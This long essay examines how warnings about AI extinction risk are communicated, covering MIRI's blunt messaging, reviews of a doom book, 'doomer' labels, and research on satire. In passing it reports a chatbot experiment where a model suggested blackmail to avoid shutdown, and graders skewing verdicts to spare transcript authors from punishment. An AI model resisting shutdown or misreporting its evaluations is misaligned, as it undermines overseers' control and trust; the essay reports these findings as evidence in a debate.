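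MIRI gives three reasons for speaking bluntly. First, it says, plenty of organisations already speak diplomatically, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public. Second, audiences are tired of political manipulation and notice it. Third, only the full message will persuade governments to do something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. The third reason is the best one, but it applies only to people who want a shutdown. A group that wants companies to publish their safety tests may not need to convince legislators that their children will die.

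MIRI accepts that its strategy may lead people to discount its staff or stop inviting them for a while, and it doesn't expect to convince a supermajority of AI experts. The strategy is also less theatrical than its reputation suggests. MIRI leaves protests to others and would like to find a spokesperson other than Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's president, Soares (2025), argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems embarrassed by their own worry teaches others to find it embarrassing. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much bigger worry. This is one anecdote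 about an unnamed politician, but it shows how a cautious speaker can sound less worried than the audience is.

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real worry, not being rude or loud. He thinks someone who believes AI is the listener's most likely cause of death should say so, rather than talk about terrorists with bioweapons because that seems more respectable. He particularly dislikes the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. He says most people who have studied the subject don't think the chance is tiny, so they misrepresent their own view when they argue this way. A reader added that people hear such appeals all the time and have learnt to ignore them.

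### One bill, two lessons

Both sides cite SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, as evidence for their position. Soares says the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and write a law that dealt with it. One drafter concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have passed.

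Soares concludes the opposite. He cites Ted Cruz, who complained that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who complained that it would protect established companies. Both men spoke as if AI were an ordinary young industry, so Soares thinks the message about extinction hadn't reached them. He also finds it fishy to warn that everybody could die and then ask for an annual report.

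Soares conceded that the veto can't settle the matter, because each of them read it as support for what he already believed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected in the comments that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and that he couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. Soares recalled thinking at the time that his version was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight.

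Soares doesn't claim that bluntness helps to pass a law this year. He is trying to change what politicians think the problem is, which might produce a better law later or none at all. Shlegeris thinks politicians have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has improved, while Soares gives much of the credit to people who spoke plainly and showed them worrying demonstrations. Either explanation could account for the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026, because he spoke very bluntly and did so two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

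Bluntness is also harder for people who are less sure of catastrophe. One commenter, writing from the point of view of someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent, said he couldn't honestly announce that AI development "should stop" without specifying how, because a badly designed halt could make things worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime and didn't foresee what would replace it. Another replied that people with this view often fail to mention that they would stop AI development if they could do it well, so politicians hear only that the work should continue.

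### A book with its conclusion on the cover

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is the clearest test of the blunt strategy so far. The title is their thesis, and they write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Chilson (2026) quotes this line in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* and answers that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

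As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains, the book also tries to prove that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. It proposes a worldwide ban, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024, and military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

The book became a bestseller, though its sales don't show that buyers agreed with it. Before publication, Soares had asked sympathetic readers to order early to help it reach the bestseller lists and attract national attention. Its rank therefore also reflects how well its supporters organised.

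He thinks the endorsements are better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Some people they reached through distant acquaintances also responded well, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But famous people they emailed cold seldom answered, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. No member of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. Their bluntness clearly didn't repel everyone. However, seven people is a very small sample, and nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison.

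### What worried reviewers disliked

The most useful criticism came from people who also fear AI. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between two claims in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One is that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence *with techniques like today's*. The other, stated in the title, omits the condition about techniques. Shlegeris has some sympathy with the first claim. Against the second, he argues that superintelligence may be decades away, and that by then researchers may have spent years working with powerful AI and dealing with its failures. He says Yudkowsky and Soares hardly explain why they are confident that this experience wouldn't save us.

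Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds a similar gap in the claim that engineers get only one try. She thinks the claim depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, but she finds only two sentences about that jump in the introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't need a sudden jump, but she can't see how he could be so certain of doom without one.

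She also calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book finds it ominous that engineers train modern AI instead of designing it by hand, because they can't write in the values they want. But in 2006 Yudkowsky expected engineers to design AI by hand, and he predicted the same catastrophe. If the danger doesn't depend on how AI is built, the current method can't be strong evidence for it.

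The tone divided reviewers more than the argument did. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and complains that the book presents its policies in the most shocking way possible. The reviewer points out that all international agreements rest on an implicit threat of force, so the book didn't need to dwell on bombing data centres. Alexander makes the same complaint about emphasis, and thinks the book's story of an AI takeover, with its secret plots and bioweapons, sounds like needlessly dramatic science fiction. Shlegeris, however, enjoyed the writing.

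Several of them recommended the book anyway. Shlegeris knows of nothing half as good at explaining the basic case to lay readers. Alexander would also give it to ordinary people, and he has reason to distrust his own advice about publicity, because fifteen years ago he gently suggested that Yudkowsky had better things to do than write Harry Potter fan fiction. Hundreds of thousands of people read the fan fiction, and Alexander still meets students at MIT who admit in private that it brought them into AI safety.

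Other reviewers were harder on the book. Collier recommends Yudkowsky's old blog posts to newcomers instead, and Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is subtitled "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the book's central claim is unproven. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, cautions that a writer can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

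Most of these objections are to the warning's certainty rather than its bluntness. Shlegeris's own version is that it is unclear whether we will survive and that AI developers aren't on track to show their systems are safe. That is still alarming, and he can defend it. The measured side therefore has a much stronger case against overclaiming than against plain speech. The reviewers also aren't the book's intended readers, and at the Harvard event about it, newcomers reacted better than self-described experts.

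### How a polite phrase misled an insider

The book also led to an argument that shows how hedging can cause misunderstanding. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, reviewed it critically. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI took him to be more or less telling governments to sit back. MacAskill answered that he thought nothing of the kind. He puts the risk from an AI takeover at 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition, and wants to try nearly everything that might help, including ways to slow AI's self-improvement.

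In his review, MacAskill had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said he had thought this might be a polite way of describing a chance of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than MacAskill's figure. Shlegeris thought the misreading was Bensinger's fault. Even so, if someone who works on the subject full time can misread a phrase like that, a busy official probably will too.

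MacAskill offers an anecdote against speaking bluntly. He once tried to persuade someone to fund AI safety who was rich enough to double the field's funding. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they found annoyingly unrealistic. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a large part of the reason. This is a guess about one person, but if he is right, blunt talk may have cost the field a doubling of its funding. He also fears that readers who believe only a decades-long ban can save them will give up. But he doesn't think that would justify misleading people about one's views, and he is undecided whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more good than harm.

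### Whether the warnings built the industry

Both sides assume that people who believe a warning will become more careful. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that many became more ambitious. Gary Marcus has also accused doomers of helping the companies, but Landau-Taylor gives more of the history:

- Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met a founder of DeepMind at one of its events.
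- Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and co-founded OpenAI months later.
- In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI.
- From 2015, effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to recruit at their conferences.

MIRI began in 2000 by trying to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, believing that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. It changed direction around 2003, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

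Some of this history concerns money and staff rather than warnings. A $30 million donation helps a company however the donor talks about extinction, so the lesson may be that people who fear AI shouldn't fund it. No one can know whether DeepMind would have found another investor, either. Landau-Taylor has better evidence that the danger was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to build AI faster. He recalls that both found this plausible and that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh it.

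He predicts that lobbying governments will fail in the same way. He thinks officials who become convinced that AI is the key to the future will develop it for the military rather than stop it. He also doubts that delay would help, since American institutions are getting worse at handling difficult problems and slower progress might deliver superintelligence to a less competent government.

People in AI safety replied that he had misunderstood why they want time. They want it mainly for research on controlling AI, which can accumulate even while governments decline. One thought he had exaggerated how many policy groups want a pause, since many ask only for transparency, safety research or the groundwork for international agreements. But others shared his fear of military AI. A commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* at the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that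 Yudkowsky's plans were very unlikely to happen soon, but argued that slower development would leave more time to learn from smaller accidents. The Hugging Face attack was an accident of this kind and makes that argument look stronger.

Landau-Taylor's charge doesn't favour the measured side, because the more moderate message, "Superintelligence is coming and careful people must build it", is a better recruiting slogan for an AI company than "nobody should build it".

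### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how they have recently begun to pay for popular media as well. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they posted in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since the previous year and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month.

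ControlAI, a British nonprofit, shows why campaigners pay for videos on other channels. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 together drew just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science show, SciShow, drew 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superintelligent AI, had 5.8 million. The film features Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. Ladish practises speaking bluntly by telling strangers in bars and airports that we might all die, and he finds that they want to hear more. But views measure only reach, and people willing to chat in a bar aren't a representative sample of the public.

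Green said in a statement that he wants to show his viewers a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of AI hype. He also said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsor evidently didn't buy his agreement. Sponsors can still pay to bring a subject to viewers' attention, so viewers need to know who paid. The newspaper doesn't describe how the videos disclosed their sponsors, or who financed *The AI Doc*.

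Critics objected for different reasons. David Sacks, who has launched his own political fund, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy said the money going to both camps had polarised the field and undermined policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo worried that many people in AI safety are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

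The clearest example of what the measured side fears is a video by Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube films about AI safety. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and at first few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. But a viewer who clicks on "murder" and finds a laboratory test may trust the next title less, and view counts don't measure that loss of trust.

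### Rules that both sides accept

Blunt and measured speakers would give a newcomer much the same advice.

One commenter who rejects the book's thesis still agreed with Soares that people should state their actual concerns without sounding ashamed, even if they believe only that the risk is real and that society should do more about it. Soares suggests telling a senator that he needn't agree, and offering to work together where their interests overlap.

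Shlegeris advises against treating a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take what we have. Soares agrees that keeping the listener's beliefs in mind is helpful and kind.

Stating one's confidence as a figure or a range, with the period it covers, would have spared MacAskill and Bensinger much of their quarrel. It also prevents a speaker from treating the risk as small with one audience and large with another, which Soares counts as a form of cowardice.

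People who warn of catastrophe should say what would change their minds. MIRI wants technical audiences to scrutinise its arguments, but it needs to do more of this. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* praised its honesty but objected to Yudkowsky's claim that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them. Another replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. They can, but they can also test their models against past temperatures, and there are no past superintelligences to test predictions against. The reviewer at Changing Lanes set a better example. He had objected that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things, but when he reposted his review, he opened with an Anthropic report that counted against him. It found that models grading transcripts gave positive verdicts about 74 per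 cent of the time when told that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author punished, and 3 per cent of the time when told that a positive verdict would.

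## How labels and satire work on an audience

A careful warning helps only if the people who hear it are willing to consider the argument. Calling the speaker a doomer, a cultist or a science fiction writer gives them a reason to dismiss the argument without refuting it, and a satirist's joke can have much the same effect. We found no experiments on the word "doomer", so any estimate of how much such labels influence people is partly guesswork, but researchers have studied how audiences respond to satire since at least the 1970s.

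### Doomers, cultists and fan fiction

The labels suggest different faults. "Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament, and "cult" suggests that the believers have stopped thinking for themselves. "Science fiction" implies that the danger is made up, and "fan fiction" implies that the people warning about it copied it from someone else's invention.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, has applied the label "fan fiction" to the scenario AI 2027 and to a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities. Bender explains the comparison in the podcast's newsletter (*AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, 2025). Fan fiction writers borrow another author's characters and world, and they can leave a lot unexplained because their readers already know and care about that world. Bender thinks AI 2027 similarly relies on a future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom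 and others imagined, and makes sense only to readers who already accept its logic.

She objects that AI 2027 presents fan fiction as original work and as fact in order to influence policymakers. She has nothing against fan fiction itself. She used to call such documents "bad fan fiction", but now prefers "disguised" fan fiction, because she is outside the fandom and can't judge how good they are.

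The label implies that AI 2027 depends on assumptions an outsider has no reason to share, and anyone could check that claim. A critic could list those assumptions and attack them one at a time, as Steven Pinker does with the idea that intelligence can grow without limit. The label alone doesn't identify a mistake, because serious planners also write stories about things that haven't happened. A city that expects a flood may describe it hour by hour, and the story is as good as the estimates behind it. Casey Mock's version of the comparison, that doomers leave out bad faith and petty rivalry, is easier to answer because it is more specific.

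The label "science fiction" can be fairly mild. Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla told TechTarget that AI ethics is about the effects on marginalised communities, "whereas AI safety is more the science fiction scenarios". He also said in the article that many people in AI safety sincerely believe in the danger. A danger's appearance in a novel isn't evidence for or against it, since moon landings were science fiction until 1969.

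### The labels in an election year

In 2026 the labels became part of American campaign politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump had called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns but can't give it to candidates.

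The best known of these committees is Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (2026). Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it wanted to protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A legislator who wants companies to test their models may not consider herself an extreme ideological gatekeeper, but she would have to deny being one before anyone discussed the tests.

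Most voters probably never saw these labels in Leading the Future's advertisements. The Los Angeles Times reports that the committee planned to talk about subjects like economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI. The labels seem better suited to influencing politicians, donors and journalists, who might worry about being associated with a fringe.

The safety side has money too. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival committee that supports stricter rules. By mid-October, Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while the safety committees had become a major source of campaign money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The labels had evidently not driven the safety movement out of politics. It is unclear whether they harmed it at all,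 because it had public opinion on its side anyway. In a Pew survey cited by the Los Angeles Times, 58 per cent of American adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

### When the origin of a belief is evidence

The best defence of these labels is that nobody has time to examine every argument, and the origin of a belief can show how reliable it is. If a friend tells you that a bridge is about to collapse, and his only reason is that he dreamed it, you can cross without consulting an engineer, because your friend could have had that dream whether or not the bridge was sound.

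Beliefs about AI could also persist for social reasons. If the members of a community read the same few authors, admire one another for taking extinction seriously and lose friends if they stop, they would probably go on believing in the danger even if it weren't real. Their agreement would therefore be weak evidence of the danger, and calling them a "cult" is a rude way of saying this.

According to TechTarget, Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Rolling Stone in 2023 that the people most worried about existential risk tend to be white, male and wealthy. People who seldom suffer from biased software may well underestimate its harm. That is a good reason to doubt how they rank the dangers of AI, but it has little bearing on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

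Showing where a belief came from can remove a reason for holding it, but can't show that it is false. A friend who fears a bridge will collapse because of a dream may still be right, and if an engineer has also found cracks in the bridge, the dream no longer matters. Fear of AI doesn't come only from one subculture. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares it, comes from neural network research rather than rationalist forums. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly considered the subject gave the same median estimate of the risk as everybody else. They may have picked up the idea from films or newspapers, but cult membership is unlikely to explain it.

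A label is only a personal attack when someone uses it to answer an argument that doesn't depend on the speaker's word. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is his own judgement, so it is fair to ask how he reached it and what his colleagues believe. Those questions don't bear on the argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off because it can't reach the goal once it is off. This argument is equally good or bad whether it comes from Hubinger, Bender or an anonymous letter, so calling it a doomer argument doesn't answer it.

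Some critics of the industry do distrust the speaker without dismissing the claim. One example is *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), from Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, said that we can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should take seriously that their technology is dangerous. She wants strict regulation to address the harm AI has already done and prevent more. Her position is sensible, provided that the evidence for the danger comes from sources other than the billionaires.

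### What laughing does to an argument

Satire attacks a target by exaggeration, irony or imitation. Researchers disagree about whether the humour makes the attack more persuasive.

One theory is that humour uses up the attention people need to object. A listener has to notice that a comedian is being ironic and work out what he means. While she does that, she may not challenge a point that she would have disputed in a newspaper editorial. A competing theory, called message discounting, is that she decides the comedian is only joking and doesn't let the joke affect her opinion.

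Satire seems both to engage an audience and to lead it to discount the message. In one experiment, 212 undergraduates read monologues by the comedian Bill Maher. In general, the funnier the students found a monologue, the more closely they read it and the less they argued with it, but the more they discounted it. These are correlations, and students who agreed with Maher may have found him funnier.

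*At Odds* (Boukes, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2015) also gives the attention theory some support. Compared with older people, young adults in the experiment became more absorbed in satire than in ordinary news. More absorbed participants argued back less and thought worse of the target. But distraction is probably not the whole explanation. In the laboratory experiment *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news*, people watched three satirical or three regular news videos about the same topics, while researchers took physiological measurements and asked questions. The videos changed viewers' attitudes mainly through their emotions, and much less through their reasoning.

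A joke may also become more persuasive over time through a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget why they dismissed it. A second experiment in the same series as the Maher study used a Chris Rock routine criticising the profit motive in medical research. The 204 undergraduates read funnier or more serious versions, with or without Rock's name. They read the funnier versions about as carefully as the serious ones but discounted them more. The funnier versions were no more persuasive at first, but had become more so a week later. This single experiment on students shows that a joke can have a delayed effect, but not how often jokes do.

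### Seventy studies and a hamburger

The broadest evidence comes from *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022), which combined 70 studies with a total of 22,969 participants. Compared with regular news, satire put people in a better mood but made them discount the message more. They learnt more from satire than from an irrelevant message or none, but no more than from regular news. Evidence that satire persuades people in general was limited.

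It was more persuasive in some circumstances, including when:

- the audience was Republican
- the participants were students
- the satire was on television, not online or in print
- the target was a person or group, not an issue

Two of the same researchers later helped to show how much such results depend on what the satire is compared with. For *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025) adapted an article from The Onion that mocked McDonald's for advertising healthier food and suggested that the company only wanted profits. Some of their 679 American and 675 Dutch participants read this article, while others read a neutral report about either the same campaign or sustainable clothing from Adidas. All the participants then said how much they trusted McDonald's.

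In both countries, people who read the satire distrusted McDonald's more than did people who read the neutral report on its campaign. The effect was larger for distrust of the company's commitment to healthy choices (0.93 in the United States and 0.65 in the Netherlands) than for distrust of the company in general (0.36 and 0.34). But readers of the satire did not distrust McDonald's significantly more than did people who had read about Adidas. Brugman and colleagues suggest that the neutral report, which contained no criticism, may have made people trust McDonald's more, which would explain some of the apparent effect of the satire.

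Brugman and colleagues had expected satire to work better on people who enjoyed it, but the more people enjoyed what they read, the less they distrusted McDonald's. That fits the theory that people discount jokes. Brugman and colleagues report that three experiments in Droog and Burgers (2024), *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news*, also found that discounting can make satire less persuasive. However, people who like McDonald's may also be more likely to enjoy an article about it. Brugman and colleagues also mention the possibility that people who dismiss a joke as meaningless don't bother to argue with it and absorb the criticism without noticing. They didn't measure how much participants argued back, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

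Satire can also make people surer of what they already think. PsyPost describes an experiment in which both serious and satirical political clips strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them. In another experiment, conducted online with 849 people, satirical fact-checks reduced agreement with false claims about crime as much as sober ones did. Neither kind made people less hostile to the other political side, and under some conditions hostility increased.

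### When both sides think they are in on the joke

Stephen Colbert spent years on television playing a conservative pundit to make fun of conservative pundits, and he rarely broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) studied whether conservatives saw the act as satire. They showed 332 American students a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviewed the left-wing radio host Amy Goodman about the Iraq war and told her that conservatives were right and liberals were wrong.

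Conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert only pretended to be joking and really meant what he said, while liberal students were more likely to think he was being satirical. Students' politics made no significant difference to how funny they found him, so both groups could laugh at the same performance while disagreeing about its target.

The effect was modest. Students' politics explained about 6 per cent of the variation in whether they thought Colbert was sincere, after LaMarre and colleagues controlled for sex, party, previous viewing and some other differences. Students who had watched the show more often were less likely to think he was sincere. The study found that both sides thought him equally funny, but it could easily have missed a small difference, because by the researchers' own calculation it had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a small effect.

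LaMarre and her colleagues also conclude that such satire polarises its audience, but their experiment can't show this because all the students watched the same clip. The students' politics could have shaped both their reading of Colbert and their opinions about the war without the clip changing either.

LaMarre and her colleagues describe an earlier case of this misreading, from a 1974 study of *All in the Family*. The comedy's creators meant viewers to laugh at Archie Bunker, a bigot, but viewers who shared his politics thought his views were legitimate. A satirist can reduce the confusion by stepping out of character, as Jon Stewart did on *The Daily Show* when he laughed at himself and commented on his own jokes.

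### Does a joke hurt more than an insult?

Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker found that satire is a harsher way to criticise someone than a direct attack, in a series of experiments described in Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025).

In the largest study, each of 1,311 people watched one of 40 YouTube videos about well-known men, such as the American footballer Tom Brady, who was accused of having footballs deflated. Half saw a parody and half saw direct criticism. The two groups thought their videos were equally critical, but those who saw a parody rated the man's reputation slightly lower (Young, 2025, *Satire “sharpens the blade” of criticism*). Something other than humour could have caused the difference, since a television sketch and a clip from a press conference differ in many other ways.

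The later experiments compared satire with direct criticism more closely. Nearly 300 people saw a photograph of the football manager José Mourinho with a satirical headline about his many sackings, a directly critical one or none. The satirical headline damaged his reputation most, and the same happened with an invented man. When another 185 people rated Mourinho, those who saw the satirical headline thought him less capable of acting with intention, of complex thought and of emotion. Jazaieri and Rucker conclude that satire harms people's reputations by making them seem less human.

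This damage may be easy to prevent. In an experiment with 477 people, the difference between satire and direct criticism disappeared when participants imagined a pleasant conversation with the target, a former chief executive of the e-cigarette company Juul. Young notes that the target may also find satire harder to answer than ordinary criticism.

These results are about a person's reputation, but they also matter for warnings about AI, because the public often has to judge a warning by who gives it. If a joke makes people think a scientist is less capable of complex thought, they will presumably also think he is less of an expert.

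### What this predicts for jokes about AI doom

None of these experiments involved jokes about AI. The predictions in the table are therefore inferences from satire about politicians, celebrities and companies, and some could easily be wrong.

| Who sees the satire | What will probably happen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People who already find AI doom silly | They enjoy it and become surer | Satirical clips strengthened views that people already held |
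| People who have hardly thought about AI risk | Their estimate of the risk changes little, but they think less of anyone the satirist mocks | Satire was more persuasive about people than issues, and it damaged reputations |
| People who fear AI and can tell the joke is on them | They discount it or argue back | People often treat a joke as irrelevant to their opinions |
| People who fear AI and see a deadpan performance | Some laugh and think it is on their side | Conservatives took Colbert's act as sincere |

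People who have hardly thought about AI risk matter most politically because they are the majority. Satire could influence them more if they are young and watch it on television, and if it mocks Eliezer Yudkowsky instead of the idea of superintelligence. The stronger effect that studies found on Republicans is a poor guide here because the satire in those studies was mostly about party politics, and both parties include people who fear AI and people who don't.

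Deadpan jokes about AI seem especially easy to misread. A comedian playing the head of an AI company might announce, "Our product may kill your children, so we're offering schools a discount." A sceptic could hear a joke about executives who exaggerate the danger to sell software, while somebody who fears extinction could hear one about executives who admit the danger and sell the software anyway. Both would laugh, and neither would have a reason to reconsider their view. The comedian could prevent this by dropping the act and saying which he meant, but that would probably spoil the joke.

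The McDonald's result suggests that the choice of comparison will matter too. Someone who watches a sketch about AI doom may end up less worried than someone who reads a frightening news report about it, but no less worried than someone who reads about shoes. A researcher who compared only the sketch and the report might conclude that the satire had calmed people, when in fact the report had frightened them.

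The sleeper effect could even work against the satirist. To make fun of the paperclip maximizer, a comedian first has to explain why a machine with a harmless goal might use up the world. Viewers may dismiss the explanation at first because it is part of a joke. LaMarre and colleagues raise the possibility that people later remember what a satirist said but not what he meant. If that happens here, some viewers will remember a fairly clear argument for worrying about AI and forget that the comedian thought it was ridiculous.

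## Satire about AI doom and how it was received

Most of the best-documented jokes about AI doom come from people who know the debate well, and few of the jokes attack the belief that AI could kill everyone.

| Work | Who mocks whom | Evidence of how people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers, 2025 | Spoof institute mocks the real ones | An entry in a directory |
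| Parody of Yudkowsky's TIME article, April 2023 | A LessWrong writer mocks the call for a worldwide halt | Votes and about 35 comments |
| Deepgeek, an April Fools' post | An Effective Altruism Forum writer mocks people who warn of doom | A reader's comment |
| Open Asteroid Impact, April 2024 | An AI safety grantmaker mocks AI companies | Views, likes and the author's own account |
| Replacement.AI, autumn 2025 | Anonymous campaigners mock AI companies | Press reports and online discussions |
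| *Saturday Night Live*, September 2026 | Television comedians mock the head of Anthropic | Press reports |

Views and upvotes indicate that people saw or enjoyed a joke, but not whether it changed their minds. No survey of these audiences has been found.

### An institute for the institutes

Dozens of small organisations with similar names work on AI alignment or related problems. The Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers offers to merge them all "into one final AI center singularity". Its homepage, *Who aligns the aligners?*, displays the logos of about 30 real organisations, with a note that the center isn't affiliated with them but its design agency thought the logos would look good. A clock counts down the days to the center's next prediction of when AGI will arrive. The center claims that 250,000 AI agents and three humans read its newsletter.

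Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers* repeats the center's mission statement without saying that it is satire. Anyone who only glances at the page could take the center for a real institute. Whoever wrote the entry may have missed the joke or deliberately played along.

The satire exaggerates the belief that the right response to a danger is to found another organisation. Someone who expects a catastrophe can laugh at that comfortably, because a field can be badly organised and still be right about the danger. The only joke about the danger itself is that researchers can't agree whether a misaligned superintelligence would destroy humanity or "just enslave and torture us forever". This joke makes fun of lurid scenarios without giving any reason to doubt them.

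The logos include that of the AI Now Institute, whose director has criticised industry leaders' warnings. Its staff might be surprised to be grouped with alignment researchers. The two camps look much the same to an outsider, which may be part of the joke.

### A ban on fire

On 1 April 2023, three days after Yudkowsky's article appeared, Matthew Barnett published a parody of it on LessWrong titled *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology* (Barnett, 2023). He later co-founded the AI company Mechanize and co-wrote the essay that calls the case for doom unfalsifiable.

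Barnett copied Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, almost line by line. Yudkowsky began by calling the six-month pause "an improvement on the margin", then complained that the pause letter asked for too little. Barnett complains just as politely that Yudkowsky's indefinite worldwide halt asks for too little.

| | Yudkowsky's article | Barnett's parody |
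|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Large AI training runs | All technology, including sharpened stones |
| A possible exception | AI trained only for biology and biotechnology | Knowledge of germ theory |
| What has a falling limit | Computing power used in training | Calories per person |
| Why the limit must fall | Training methods become more efficient | Natural selection may make people smarter |
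| What inspectors track | The chips used to train AI | Gazelles |
| What happens to cheats | An airstrike on the data centre | Strangling, by hand |

The joke works because Barnett keeps most of the reasoning. He accepts that a large training run could kill everybody, and that any exception to a ban makes such a run more likely. It follows that a world with hand axes is slightly more dangerous than one without, since people with hand axes might rebuild civilization and eventually, after thousands of years, its data centres.

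Barnett's version leaves out the point at which the danger begins, so its ban extends to tables and cloth. Yudkowsky wrote that the key issue is what happens "after AI gets to smarter-than-human intelligence". If the danger begins there, a government can forbid the largest training runs and leave farms, hospitals and ordinary computers alone.

He also leaves out how many people the remedy would kill. Before farming, the world held perhaps a few million people, so a return to that life would kill nearly all of today's 8 billion. A 95 per cent chance of extinction, roughly Yudkowsky's estimate, comes to 7.6 billion expected deaths. Even on that estimate, Barnett's ban would kill more people than it saved, counting only people now alive. At Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9 per cent, the ban would kill about as many as it saved.

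A believer could therefore deny that the parody refutes their view. It is a fairer challenge to anyone who also counts all the people who might ever be born. A few million survivors could have descendants for a very long time, so destroying civilization to prevent extinction might seem worthwhile. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which could kill billions, and a reader may reasonably ask him how much harm would be too much.

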